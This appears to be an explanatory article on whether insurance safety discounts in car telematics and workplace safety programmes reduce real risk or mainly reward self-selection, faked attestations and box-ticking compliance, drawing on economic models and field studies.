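# Whether insurance discounts for safety reduce risk or reward checklist compliance

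## How a safety discount works and how its effect can be measured

Under an insurance contract, a customer pays a regular price, the premium, and the insurer pays for certain losses. Before selling a policy, the insurer decides whom to insure, at what price and on what conditions, which is called underwriting. Many insurers charge less to customers who appear safer. Car insurers have tried discounts for drivers who let a device record their speed and braking, workplace insurers for employers whose safety programme has passed an audit, and cyber insurers, which cover hacking and data loss, for companies that protect their computers with a second login step. A market for insuring artificial intelligence is now forming, with start-ups competing to price the risk and provide cover, according to a post on the blog of the research institute LawAI.

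A safety discount can benefit an insurer by encouraging customers to take more care, which reduces accidents, or by attracting customers who were already careful and cost less to insure. Only the first effect makes anyone safer, but ordinary claims figures do not separate the two.

Safety discounts address an old problem in insurance economics called moral hazard, which is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else pays for losses. A firm whose policy fully covers a warehouse fire, for example, gains little by installing sprinklers. The standard remedy is to leave part of the loss with the customer, either as a deductible (the first slice of any loss) or as a percentage of the whole. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) surveys the theory of such contracts.

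A safety discount gives customers a financial reason to take precautions. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, made the best-known case that insurers can improve safety this way. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they compare premiums that vary with care to a tax on the harm an activity causes. Customers who can install a safety measure cheaply will do so and get the lower premium, and the rest will pay more, so nobody has to impose the same rule on everyone. One of their examples is LoJack, a transmitter that helps owners recover a stolen car, for which insurers often took 20 percent off the premium.

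### What a discount can reward

A practice-based discount rewards customers for having a safety measure or programme in place. The insurer's evidence is often an attestation, the customer's signed statement that the measure exists. An attestation is easy to collect, but the insurer learns little from it about whether the measure works.

Other discounts reward behaviour that the insurer monitors. The main example is telematics, in which a device or phone records how someone drives. The insurer sees driving as it happens, but only the part that the sensor picks up.

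Under experience rating, the insurer sets a customer's premium by that customer's own past claims. The insurer does not need to know which precautions work, because any precaution that prevents a claim counts toward a lower premium. But where losses are rare, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because many risky firms avoid losses by chance. If some firms have a 2% risk of a loss each year and others have a 6% risk, about 90% of the safer firms will have a clean record after five years, but so will about 73% of the riskier ones. Experience rating also works less well when claims come long after the conduct that caused them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of asbestos, where the costly lawsuits came decades after the exposure, too late for a higher premium to change anyone's conduct.

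### Four reasons why recorded claims can fall

The first possibility is real prevention. The customer does something differently and fewer losses occur.

Self-selection can also make a discount appear to reduce risk when no one has changed their behaviour. Safer customers join a discount scheme more often because they already have the safety measure in place or expect to score well. Suppose 500 firms each have a 2% yearly risk of a loss and another 500 each have a 6% risk, and that 400 of the safer firms join the scheme but only 100 of the riskier ones do.

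| | Firms at 2% risk | Firms at 6% risk | Expected losses per year | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 400 | 100 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Non-members | 100 | 400 | 26 | 5.2% |

Members have 46% fewer losses than non-members, but the 1,000 firms together still expect 40 losses a year, the same as before the scheme existed. An insurer could truthfully advertise the 46% and could also profit from the difference, because it now knows which customers to charge less. Trout lists this sorting among insurers' ordinary business reasons for taking an interest in safety, because a customer's willingness to reduce risk helps identify a profitable customer. An insurer's continued use of a discount is therefore poor evidence that the discount prevents losses.

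Claims suppression means discouraging or hiding claims for losses that did occur. An employer whose premium rises with each injury claim can improve its claims record by making the workplace safer, or by paying to treat a cut hand out of petty cash and asking the worker not to report it.

Superficial compliance means meeting the wording of a requirement without reducing the risk it was meant to reduce. It often leaves claims unchanged, so the insurer gives up premium and gets nothing back. But paperwork can lower what the insurer pays even when it does not lower harm. Trout stresses the difference between harm and liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. A firm may defeat a lawsuit it would otherwise have lost because it has a thick file of training certificates, or because it destroyed records of its own negligence. In both cases the insurer pays less, but the same people get hurt. When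 legal manoeuvring costs less than prevention, Trout expects liability insurers to prefer it, and he calls this the most severe way regulation through insurance can fail.

### When the real measure pays better than faking it

A firm's choice comes down to two conditions. Let D be the yearly discount for a safety measure and k the yearly cost of the measure. The measure also saves the firm u in losses that its policy would not have covered, such as the deductible and lost working time. The firm gains by installing the measure, compared with doing nothing, when

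D + u > k.

The firm could also sign the attestation and skip the measure. Let a be the cost of faking, q the chance that the insurer finds out, and F the penalty on top of losing the discount. Faking then brings an expected gain of (1 − q)D − qF − a, while the real measure brings D + u − k. The real measure is the better choice when

q(D + F) + u + a > k.

Suppose the discount is $15,000, the measure costs $20,000 and saves $8,000 in uninsured losses, faking it costs $1,000, and the penalty for faking is $50,000. Without the discount, a firm would lose $12,000 by installing the measure. With the discount it gains $3,000, so the first condition holds. But a firm that fakes the measure and is certain not to be caught gains $14,000. Installing the measure is more profitable than faking it only if q × 65,000 + 9,000 exceeds 20,000, where q is the chance of detection. This requires q to be above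 about 17%, or roughly one in six.

When nobody checks, q is zero, so D drops out of the second condition, leaving u + a > k. Doubling the discount to $30,000 would raise the honest firm's gain to $18,000 and the faker's to $29,000. The faker gains $11,000 more than the honest firm whatever the size of the discount. A bigger discount can make the measure affordable, but without checks it cannot make honesty the better choice. Light checking helps only a little. At a 5% chance of detection, the discount would have to exceed $170,000, or the penalty $205,000, for the honest firm to gain more than the faker.

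Faking also limits the discount an insurer can afford to offer. If the measure saves $20,000 in claims per firm but half of the firms that attest to it are faking, the insurer saves an average of $10,000 per firm, less than the $15,000 discount.

Ben-Shahar and Logue describe a common method in which the insurer accepts the answers on an application unless something looks odd, and investigates only those customers who later make a claim. If it finds a material falsehood, it cancels the policy and refuses to pay. They defend this as a cheap way to keep applicants truthful, since the insurer need investigate only a fraction of them. If a firm has a 2% chance of a claim each year, its yearly chance of detection is at most 2%, so under the second condition the penalty must exceed $535,000 for honesty to be the less expensive choice. Refusal of a large claim can easily cost a firm that much. The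 threat is weaker for a firm that the loss would bankrupt anyway, because it has little more to lose when the insurer refuses to pay.

The two conditions cover only money. Some managers will not sign a false statement no matter how much money is at stake, and others sign in good faith for a measure that turns out to work badly.

### Rewarding what the insurer can measure

Even an honest customer may respond to a discount in ways that do not reduce risk. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their leading example is a teacher paid by pupils' test scores. Such pay may produce harder work, but it also moves the teacher's attention away from curiosity, creative thinking and writing and toward whatever the test covers. (They also mention a teacher in South Carolina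 who passed answers to her classes in 1989 to improve her own rating, which is plain faking.)

In the simplest version of their model, with one measured and one unmeasured task and no adjustment for risk, the best reward for a unit of effort on the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an hour on tasks that a safety auditor will inspect prevents $100 of losses but displaces half an hour of care that no auditor sees, and that this care is worth $120 an hour. The best reward is then $100 minus $60, or $40 an hour. If the unseen care is worth $250 an hour, the formula gives minus $25, and the insurer does better to offer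 no reward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a flat wage beats any incentive pay if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and the two tasks compete for the same attention. In their example, a homeowner could pay a builder a bonus for finishing on time, but the bonus would draw all of the builder's effort to speed and leave none for care and good advice. The proof needs both assumptions, and safety work does not always meet them. A firm can hire more people instead of moving the ones it has. The tasks may also support each other. A supervisor who walks the site to fill in an inspection form, for example, will notice other hazards on the way. In that case C₁₂ is negative and the best reward goes up. Evidence is needed to tell whether a safety discount crowds out other care or encourages it, and the answer can differ from one measure to the next.

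In the model, an employer can reduce the problem by giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, or by restricting the activities that compete for attention. An insurer has less control over how a customer organises its work, but it can choose a measure that is harder to satisfy without reducing risk.

### How researchers separate prevention from the rest

Insurers often quote the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned. It is a poor guide to safety because it also depends on the insurer's prices. If a 15% discount cuts the premium from $10,000 to $8,500 and claims stay at $6,000, the ratio rises from 60% to 71% even though the risk has not changed. A general price increase would lower the ratio, also without changing the risk.

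Self-selection can bias a comparison of members with non-members, so researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among participants with the change among similar non-participants. Suppose that, for the firms in the table above, members' loss rate fell from 2.8% in the year before a scheme began to 2.2% in the year after, while non-members' rate fell from 5.2% to 4.8%. A simple comparison of the rates after the scheme began would show members with 54% fewer losses. But members' rate fell by 0.6 percentage points and non-members' by 0.4. If members' rate had fallen only as much as non-members', it would have been 2.4%, so the estimated effect of the scheme is a reduction of 0.2 points, or about 8%.

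The estimate assumes that losses in both groups would have moved in parallel without the scheme. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) explains that the change in the comparison group has to capture every influence on the outcome except the scheme. The estimate also depends on the choice of scale. If losses would have fallen by the same proportion in both groups, rather than by the same number of percentage points, members would have reached about 2.6% without the scheme, and the estimated effect nearly doubles to 15%.

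Researchers usually check whether losses in the two groups moved together in earlier years. This check is useful, but *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) warns against treating it as proof, because trends can be parallel before a scheme and diverge afterwards for reasons other than the scheme. For example, a firm might hire a capable safety manager who signs it up for the discount and also fixes the machines. Losses would then fall just after the firm joins, but they would have fallen without the discount too.

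Matching is another common method. The researcher pairs each participant with a non-participant of similar size, industry and location, and compares the two. This usually reduces the differences between the groups without removing them, as *Statistical matching for conservation science* notes, and it cannot account for traits that nobody recorded, such as a manager's attitude to risk. Many studies therefore combine matching with difference-in-differences. *The effects of patient education programs on medication use*, a study of patients with asthma and chronic lung disease, explains that the second method removes fixed differences that matching missed, but not anything that changes after the match.

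Matching on past claims can make the estimate worse because of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. In a typical year, 40 of the 1,000 firms have a loss. If an insurer sent those 40 to a safety course that taught them nothing, about two of them would have a loss the next year, and the course would appear to have prevented 95% of losses.

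Suppose a researcher tries to make the comparison fair by keeping only members and non-members with no loss in the past year. Both groups then start with a loss rate of zero, but most of the members are safe firms, and most of the non-members are risky firms that had a lucky year. In the following year their loss rates return to about 2.8% and 5.2%, so a difference-in-differences estimate shows a benefit of 2.4 percentage points even though the scheme had no effect. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* describes how matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others.

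Comparing members of a discount scheme with non-members can also understate the discount's effect. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that LoJack protects cars that do not have it, since thieves cannot tell which cars do. Non-members then benefit from the scheme too, which reduces the measured difference between the two groups.

Assigning the offer by lottery would deal with self-selection far better than any of these adjustments. It would not reduce claims suppression, because customers who win the discount have the same reason to hide losses as those who choose it, so claims could fall even if losses did not. Researchers therefore also need an outcome that customers cannot easily hide, such as deaths or hospital admissions. Direct inspection is the surest way to find superficial compliance.

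### Insurers as private regulators

Safety discounts are part of a wider debate about whether insurance can do some of what government regulation does. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that it can, and sometimes does it better. Insurers hold large databases of claims and compete on price, so an insurer that finds a cheap way to reduce losses can require it, charge less and win customers. Once a policy is in force, every loss prevented also saves the insurer money. Besides pricing, Ben-Shahar and Logue list coaching, private safety codes, research and refusing to insure as ways insurers can reduce risk.

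Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, the law professors who named this view the "regulation thesis", think it is overstated. They argue that most of what insurers do about risk only limits the extra carelessness that insurance itself creates. For instance, they regard a deductible as simply the absence of insurance for part of the loss. Trout finds this misleading, because even a small deductible can have an outsized effect on behaviour. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat question insurers' motives. They argue that insurers as a group depend on risk and have a long-term interest in its continuing, though they accept that each insurer gains in the short run when its own customers take care. Cyber insurance has become a test case, and in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that it did little to strengthen security.

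Trout observes that both camps have mostly collected examples. He offers a usable test, though he has an interest in the answer because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. Insurance reduces harm on balance only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. This is possible only if the firm was taking too little care before it bought insurance, for example because it could not pay for all the harm it might cause or because its founders were overconfident. Trout expects the most from insurance against rare catastrophes that strike outsiders. He expects less where the victims are a company's own customers, because the market already punishes unsafe products to some extent. He does not quantify these effects.

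Trout's test is harder to pass than the one most studies of discounts apply. Suppose that buying insurance makes a firm careless and raises its yearly risk of a loss from 4% to 5%, and that a discount then lowers it to 4.5%. A well-designed study of insured firms would find that the discount cut losses by a tenth, but the firm would still be more likely to have a loss than it was without insurance.

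## Car insurance that tracks how people drive

Car insurers can record how customers drive as well as how often they file claims, so researchers can study their discounts more closely than most. Nearly one in five US drivers had joined a programme that sets premiums partly by recorded driving, according to a 2023 industry survey cited in *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025). Nine of the ten largest US insurers offer such programmes, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*.

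### From sign-up to discount

*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) describes a tracking programme that one large US insurer offered to about 135,000 new customers in 15 states between 2012 and 2014. About 30% accepted. They got an immediate discount, on average 5%, and a small device to plug into the car. The device recorded miles, hard braking and other features of their driving, and beeped at every hard brake. Customers could also follow their daily score in an app.

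After 75 days, the insurer replaced the joining discount with one based on the customer's score so far. Customers could then remove the device and keep a permanent discount, or keep the device for up to 26 weeks to try for a better one. The permanent discount could reach 25% and averaged 12%. The insurer never raised a premium because of a bad score, so customers risked no money by joining.

The insurer kept its scoring formula secret, but the researchers could estimate part of it. In the online appendix to *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, the published version of the study, each hard brake is associated with a loss of 3.8 points from the day's score, and each mile driven with a loss of 0.18 points. One hard brake is therefore associated with about the same loss as 21 miles of driving. These two measures account for 57% of the variation in daily scores.

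The appendix also estimates what drove the permanent discount. Each extra point on a customer's average score was associated with a discount 0.19 percentage points larger, and each extra week of monitoring with one 0.61 percentage points larger. In practice, the insurer paid much more for data than for better driving. For the average member, who paid about $112 a month before discounts, raising the average score by five points was worth about $1 a month, while staying until week 26 instead of leaving in week 11 was worth about $10.

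Newer programmes often use a phone app. The app can also detect when a driver is handling the phone, but it has to determine whether the phone's owner is the driver or a passenger. Consumers' Checkbook notes that some insurers may raise premiums for drivers who score badly, and that a few, including Root and Metromile, require every customer to accept monitoring.

### Claims during and after monitoring

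The best evidence on accidents comes from *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021). They obtained records on more than a million customers of a major US insurer in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, including the claims of customers who never joined its monitoring programme. The programme worked much like the one above. New customers could accept a plug-in device for their first six-month policy period, and the insurer adjusted their later premiums. It told them that high mileage, night driving, speeding and harsh braking counted against them, but not by how much.

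Jin and Vasserman had no claims records from before customers joined the insurer, so they used difference-in-differences around the end of monitoring instead of the beginning. If monitoring makes people drive more carefully, claims by drivers in the programme should rise after the device is removed, relative to claims by other drivers over the same periods. If the programme only attracts drivers who are already careful, the gap between the two groups should stay the same.

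In the first six months, members averaged 0.014 fewer claims than comparable non-members, against an average of about 0.05 for all customers. The gap narrowed by 0.009 after monitoring ended. Changed driving therefore accounts for about 64% of the original gap, and the remaining 36% is due to safer drivers being more likely to join.

The 0.009 amounts to a 23% lower claim rate while the device was in use. Members had the device for an average of 142 days of the six months, so Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full period of monitoring would lower claims by about 30%. They did not find that the two groups' claims moved apart in later periods, when nobody was monitored.

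Unreported accidents are unlikely to explain the fall in claims. Jin and Vasserman looked at liability claims, which involve another driver or owner who wants to be paid, and the insurer's surcharge for a claim did not depend on whether the customer had joined. Members therefore had no extra reason to hide an accident. Fewer miles could explain part of the fall, since the claim rate is per six months, not per mile, but driving less also prevents accidents.

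In Jin and Vasserman's study, about 27% of drivers who started monitoring did not finish. Nearly all of them left during a two-month grace period, when the insurer told them what discount to expect. Jin and Vasserman counted these drivers as unmonitored. When they included everyone who had started, the estimated effect of a full period was larger. They cannot separate the effect of the discount from the effect of knowing that someone is watching. Their estimate also covers only volunteers, who may find it easier than other people to drive more carefully.

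The effect across all the insurer's customers was much smaller, because only 10% to 20% of new customers completed monitoring. If 15 in 100 complete it and their claims fall by 30%, the claims of all 100 fall by about 4% in the first six months. Over two years, with monitoring only at the start, the reduction is about 1%.

The scores still predicted claims after the device was removed. In the next policy period, the best-scoring fifth of members had 60% fewer claims than non-members, and the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more. A discount based on six months of unusually careful driving can therefore still go to lower-risk drivers, even though it no longer makes them drive carefully.

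### Why most drivers decline

Jin and Vasserman built a statistical model of customers' choices to find out why so few joined. They estimate that the average driver would have to expect a gain of $93, or 12% of a year's premium, to accept monitoring. This figure combines privacy concerns, the effort of driving more carefully and the nuisance of another decision, which they cannot separate with their data. The required gain is lower for safer drivers, which strengthens self-selection. Some customers of the insurer that Soleymanian and colleagues studied also seem to have wanted as little monitoring as possible. About 15% of members removed the device in weeks 11 and 12, just after they became entitled to a permanent discount.

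Despite the low take-up, Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme created a net gain of about $13 per driver per year, counting customers, the insurer and its competitors. Safer driving produced 64% of that gain. Competitors lost money because the insurer used its private information to offer the safest drivers prices the others could not match, which kept those drivers from leaving.

The insurer could have earned more by paying people more to join and less for a good score. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the study, reports that this pricing would raise the net gain to about $21 per driver. But this estimate rests on the assumption that monitoring reduces risk by the same amount for everyone, whatever the reward. If drivers take less care when a good score earns them less, the true gain would be smaller.

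### Hard braking as a stand-in for crashes

Soleymanian and colleagues could see how driving changed from week to week, but they had no claims to analyse. They report that members braked hard 21% less often after six months of monitoring. Hard braking fell for about six weeks and the overall score rose for about eleven, and neither improvement reversed before week 26. Daily mileage did not fall, perhaps because people still had to get to work.

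The average score of everyone still in the programme rose from 62.1 in the first week to 67.9 in the last. Among the drivers who stayed for all 26 weeks, it rose from 63.9 to 67.9, so about a third of the apparent improvement came from lower-scoring drivers leaving. To avoid this self-selection problem, the main analysis compares each driver only with his or her own first week.

The size of the fall in hard braking is uncertain, however. In the 2017 draft's main model, drivers brake hard 0.61 fewer times a day by week 26. The draft gives a first-week average of 5.5 a day in one place and about 4 for each age group in another, so the fall would be 11% to 15%. The published abstract still gives 21%.

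The study also had no comparison group of unmonitored drivers, because the insurer had no devices in their cars. Members may have started driving more gently the day they plugged in the device, so a comparison with the first week would miss part of the effect. Or they may have improved for another reason, such as getting used to a new car. Drivers in states with higher premiums, where the same percentage discount is worth more money, improved their scores more (by 5.7 points versus 4.6). This suggests that money mattered, but the comparison is between four states and eleven others that may differ in other ways.

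Hard braking is linked to crashes. Ebert and colleagues cite research in which unsafe drivers braked hard more than four times as often as safe ones. In another study they cite, drivers with high rates of hard braking and rapid acceleration were 7% more likely to crash in the following month. A driver who often brakes hard may be following too closely or looking away from the road.

But these comparisons are between different drivers, so they help an insurer predict who will crash without showing how many crashes a driver would avoid by braking hard less often. A driver can improve their score by leaving more space, which makes them safer, or by speeding through a changing light to avoid braking, which does not. Researchers also define hard braking differently. Ebert and colleagues counted any deceleration of at least 0.30 g (three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity), while some others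 start at 0.40 g and so count fewer events.

The appendix to the published study shows that two years after joining, members' insurance scores, which reflect past claims, age and other risk factors, had improved by 0.41 points more than those of non-members. The average customer scored about 52, so the difference is tiny. The analysis adjusts only for age, sex and state, so the difference may exist because safer drivers were more likely to join.

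### Trials of feedback and payment

Ebert and colleagues recruited drivers across the United States through social media advertisements and recorded their driving with a phone app for six weeks. They then randomly assigned 1,449 of them to four groups for the next twelve weeks. The control group received no feedback. Another group received a small version of a typical insurance programme: weekly text messages with scores for speeding, braking, acceleration and phone use, safety tips, and up to $100 at the end for safe driving overall. The other two groups were offered the same payment but concentrated on one behaviour at a time, which the researchers chose for one group and the drivers chose for themselves in the other.

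All three groups drove more safely than the control group. They spent 11% to 13% less time speeding, braked hard 16% to 21% less often and accelerated rapidly 16% to 25% less often. Focusing on one behaviour did not produce a clear advantage. The control group also knew the app was recording, so these differences come from the feedback and payment, not from being watched.

In the trial's standard-feedback group, hard braking fell only slightly, from 8.5 to about 7.8 times per 100 miles. In the control group it rose from 8.8 to about 9.7, perhaps because drivers stopped thinking about the app. Without the control group, a before-and-after comparison would have missed more than half of the benefit. If the same upward trend occurred among the insurance customers whom Soleymanian and colleagues studied, their method would have understated the programme's effect.

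Money seems to have played a modest part in the improvement. Drivers in the three groups earned on average only $2.67 more than the control group would have earned for its scores. They may not have realised how little their effort would pay, or they may have responded mainly to the feedback. No group received feedback without payment, so the trial does not show which explanation is right.

Phone use did not fall in any group, possibly because of how the scores were designed. At the start, drivers handled their phones for 6.3% of driving time and sped for 4.0% of it. The app's formula, which insurers also use, converted these figures to scores of 93 out of 100 for phone use and only 71 for speed. Drivers concluded that their phone habits were fine, and only about a quarter tried to improve them. Ebert and colleagues recommend putting the scores on a common scale before showing them to drivers.

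In *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024) studied phone use among 2,020 customers of the insurer Progressive who had already joined its app programme. At the time, phone use did not affect these customers' premiums. For seven weeks in 2019, some received weekly messages comparing their phone use with that of similar drivers, some could earn money for low phone use, and some had both. At the start, a typical driver handled the phone for 216 seconds per hour.

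| Weekly comparison with similar drivers | Payment | Change in handheld phone use against control, seconds per hour (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | −22 (−51 to 6) |
| No | Up to $50 at the end | −18 (−46 to 10) |
| Yes | Up to $50 at the end | −38 (−69 to −8) |
| Yes | Up to $7.15 a week, presented as money to lose | −56 (−87 to −26) |
| Yes | Up to $14.29 a week, presented as money to lose | −42 (−72 to −13) |

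The treatment closest to an ordinary insurance discount, a payment at the end without weekly messages, had no clear effect. The three combinations of messages and money reduced phone use by 15% to 21%, and doubling the money did not help. But the differences among the five treatments could be due to chance, so the trial does not prove that a combination works better than money alone. The heaviest phone users, whose improvement would matter most for safety, did not change their phone use, and hard braking did not fall in any group.

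Neither trial measured insurance claims, and both were too small to do so usefully. At the claim rate in Jin and Vasserman's data, a group of 360 drivers would make about eight liability claims in twelve weeks. A 30% reduction would mean two or three fewer claims, which chance could easily produce. The *FEEDBACK trial* is aimed directly at crashes. Under its protocol, each driver in the treatment group gets an account of AU$120 and loses AU$24 for every month they miss a safety target.

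### When the monitoring stops

Insurers that monitor for a few months and then fix the discount rely on customers to keep driving well afterward, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In Jin and Vasserman's data, claims rose as soon as monitoring ended. The reductions in phone use that Delgado and colleagues achieved had also disappeared in the weeks after the messages and payments stopped, a period that averaged 40 days.

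Ebert and colleagues found more persistence. Six weeks after the feedback ended, all three groups still had better overall scores than the control group, although only one still had a clearly lower rate of hard braking. They suggest that twelve weeks was long enough for drivers to form habits, and that this should reassure insurers. But during those six weeks the app was still recording, and drivers still received small payments to keep it running. The trial therefore shows the effect of ending feedback and rewards, but not of removing the device. Jin and Vasserman's result includes the effect of removing it, so it is the better guide to a programme in which the customer sends the device back.

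Jin and Vasserman might still have missed some lasting improvement. Without claims records from before monitoring, they cannot tell whether members went back to their old claim rate or to a slightly lower one. They looked for lasting learning among drivers with earlier speeding violations and found no clear evidence of it.

If people drive carefully only while they are recorded, continuous monitoring suits an insurer that wants to prevent accidents. Its long-run effect is uncertain, because the customers studied by Jin and Vasserman and by Soleymanian and colleagues had the device for about six months at most. Customers would also have to accept more monitoring, and many already refuse a short trial. An insurer that mainly wants to identify safe drivers has little reason to keep monitoring, since a few months of data already predict later claims well.

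### Better scores without safer driving

Driving carefully only during the trial period is the best documented way for a score to mislead. It differs from cheating because it does prevent accidents. The score is wrong only as a forecast, since it makes drivers look safer than they will be once the device is gone.

Customers can cheat when an app lets them correct its record of who was driving. The Progressive app guessed whether the customer was the driver or a passenger on each trip, and customers had five days to correct it. A driver who had spent a trip texting could relabel it as a passenger trip so that it would not count. Delgado and colleagues anticipated this and repeated their analysis with the app's original labels. The same three treatments still reduced phone use, so relabelling does not explain their results. But this was one trial with small payments, and a customer with a large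 premium at stake has a stronger reason to relabel. Plug-in devices have a different weakness, which is that they record the car whoever is driving. Jin and Vasserman avoided most of this problem by studying only policies with one driver and one car.

A customer can also leave the phone at home or switch it off before a late or hurried trip, and the score would then be based on an unrepresentative set of trips. An insurer could compare the recorded miles with the car's odometer to check for missing trips. None of these studies measured how often customers avoid recording trips in this way.

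There is better evidence of people collecting rewards without driving. Ebert and colleagues at first paid $15 to anyone who installed the app, and some people opened several accounts. To stop them from using temporary phone numbers to collect the payment repeatedly, the researchers began requiring participants to record at least four trips as a driver in the first week. Jin and Vasserman found customers who received a perfect score because they had kept the device plugged in for enough days without driving, and excluded them from the analysis. Some of these customers may not have needed the car, but their scores were indistinguishable from those of excellent drivers.

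Most worryingly, drivers might avoid a manoeuvre that lowers their score even when it is the safe thing to do. For example, a driver trying to protect a discount could hesitate to brake for a child in the road and kill the child. Because of this risk, Ebert and colleagues told participants to slam on the brakes if they needed to prevent a crash. None of the studies measured whether drivers hesitate in this way. In the programme that Jin and Vasserman studied, claims fell while the device was in the car, so if such hesitation was common, other improvements must have outweighed it.

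## Workplace discounts for passing a safety audit in the United States and Canada

Workplace insurers usually have to rely on documents and occasional visits to judge safety, whereas car insurers can record nearly every trip a customer makes. Workplace insurers mainly sell workers' compensation insurance, which pays for medical care and lost wages when someone gets hurt at work. The law requires most employers to have it. Several states and provinces reduce the premium for employers that can show an official or auditor that they manage safety well.

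### Pennsylvania's safety committees

Since 1994, Pennsylvania has offered employers 5% off the premium if they have a certified safety committee. According to the Pennsylvania Department of Labor & Industry's *State-Certified Workplace Safety Committee Program*, the committee needs at least two members from management and two from the workforce, must meet every month, and must have existed for six months before the employer applies. All members need yearly training in running the committee, finding hazards, investigating accidents and dealing with substance abuse, which a one-hour webinar can cover. The employer must keep agendas, attendance lists and minutes for five years. To renew, it attests that the committee still meets these requirements, which can all be met without fixing any hazards.

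Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, used injury claims from 1998 to 2005 and audits of the committees to study which firms joined and what happened to injuries. Firms were more likely to join if they were larger, had no union, were in a dangerous industry or had a higher injury rate, so self-selection brought in riskier firms.

Liu and colleagues found that injury rates fell no more at participating firms than at matched firms that had not joined the programme. They estimated each firm's probability of joining from its characteristics, then compared participants with non-participants that had been about equally likely to join, a method called propensity score matching. A simple comparison of injury rates, without matching, would have made the programme look harmful.

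They then looked only at participants whose committees had undergone an audit. Injury rates fell more at firms that complied well with the requirements than at firms that complied poorly. Firms that trained their committee members had fewer injuries afterwards, but many firms skipped the training or broke other rules. In an earlier version of the study, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008) concluded that the programme probably prevents injuries at firms that carry it out, but that too few did so to change the overall result.

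This is plausible because if a quarter of participants complied and cut their injuries by 10%, the average reduction across all participants would be 2.5%, which a study could easily miss. But firms chose whether to comply, and those that did may have had better managers, so their injuries could have fallen faster even if the committees achieved nothing.

The overall result gives some reason to take seriously the second explanation, that compliance merely separated well-managed firms from badly managed ones. Suppose injury rates fell by 10% among participants and non-participants alike, and by 15% among the 30% of participants with good compliance. Rates among the other 70% of participants must then have fallen by only about 8%, less than among non-participants, which is consistent with this explanation. If committees reduced injuries where firms took them seriously and made no difference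 elsewhere, the poor compliers should have matched the non-participants, and participants as a whole should have done slightly better. However, a study of this kind cannot reliably detect so small a difference. Settling the matter would take an experiment, for example one in which the state randomly chose which participants to inspect strictly.

Pennsylvania's 5% discount has also cost insurers more than it has saved them. The Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau collects claims data from the state's insurers, and its *Certified Safety Committee Program 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2026) covers 2006 to 2022. It calculates the price adjustment that would have given participants the same loss ratio (claims per dollar of premium) as other eligible employers. That adjustment was a surcharge of 2% on average, and 4% for 2022. Since participants received 5% off instead, their loss ratio was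 about 7% higher than that of the other employers.

The committees may still have prevented injuries, because the bureau's starting premium already reflects each employer's past claims. If a committee reduced injuries years ago, the employer's starting premium would have fallen too, and its loss ratio would look ordinary. The figures do show that participants are not a low-risk group whose premiums were too high before the discount. PCRB adds that insurers make other price adjustments, so participants did not necessarily pay too little overall.

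Only 2% to 3% of eligible policies take part, though they account for about 20% of the premium. Participants pay an average premium of $94,500, compared with $11,100 for all eligible employers. A 5% discount therefore saves the average participant about $4,700 a year and the average eligible employer about $550. If four people meet for an hour each month, they use 48 hours of working time a year, so the average eligible employer saves less than $12 per hour, not counting time spent on training. A small employer that joins for the money alone therefore has little reason to do more than the minimum.

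### Massachusetts and the year after a bad year

In November 1990, Massachusetts introduced a discount that depended more on results, for employers in the assigned risk pool, which covers those that cannot find an insurer in the ordinary market. They received a credit if they hired an approved loss management firm to help prevent injuries and get injured workers back to work. The credit lasted up to four years. It halved in the third year and again in the fourth, because by then experience rating should have started to lower the premium of any employer with fewer claims.

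The maximum credit was 10% at first and later 15%. Its size depended mainly on how well the loss management firm's clients had reduced their losses over the past seven years. A firm with poor results could offer new clients only a small credit, so it had a reason to help clients reduce losses, not just complete paperwork.

Mahler and Blomstrom, in *Evaluation of the Qualified Loss Management Program for Massachusetts Workers' Compensation*, followed 1,803 participants with policies starting between September 1990 and August 1993. Participants' loss ratios improved by more than 30% on average, relative to the rest of the market. This comparison is a proportional form of difference-in-differences. If participants' loss ratio fell by 30% while the market's fell by 20%, the improvement would be 12.5%, because 0.70 is 12.5% less than 0.80.

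However, participants started with a much higher loss ratio than the market, and employers are most likely to seek help after a bad year, so part of the improvement is probably regression to the mean. Suppose participants had $1.20 in claims per dollar of premium in the year before they joined, while the market average was $0.80. If half of the extra $0.40 was bad luck, their claims would fall to $1.00 the next year without any help, an apparent 17% improvement. Bad luck would have to account for 90% of the extra claims to produce a 30% improvement on its own.

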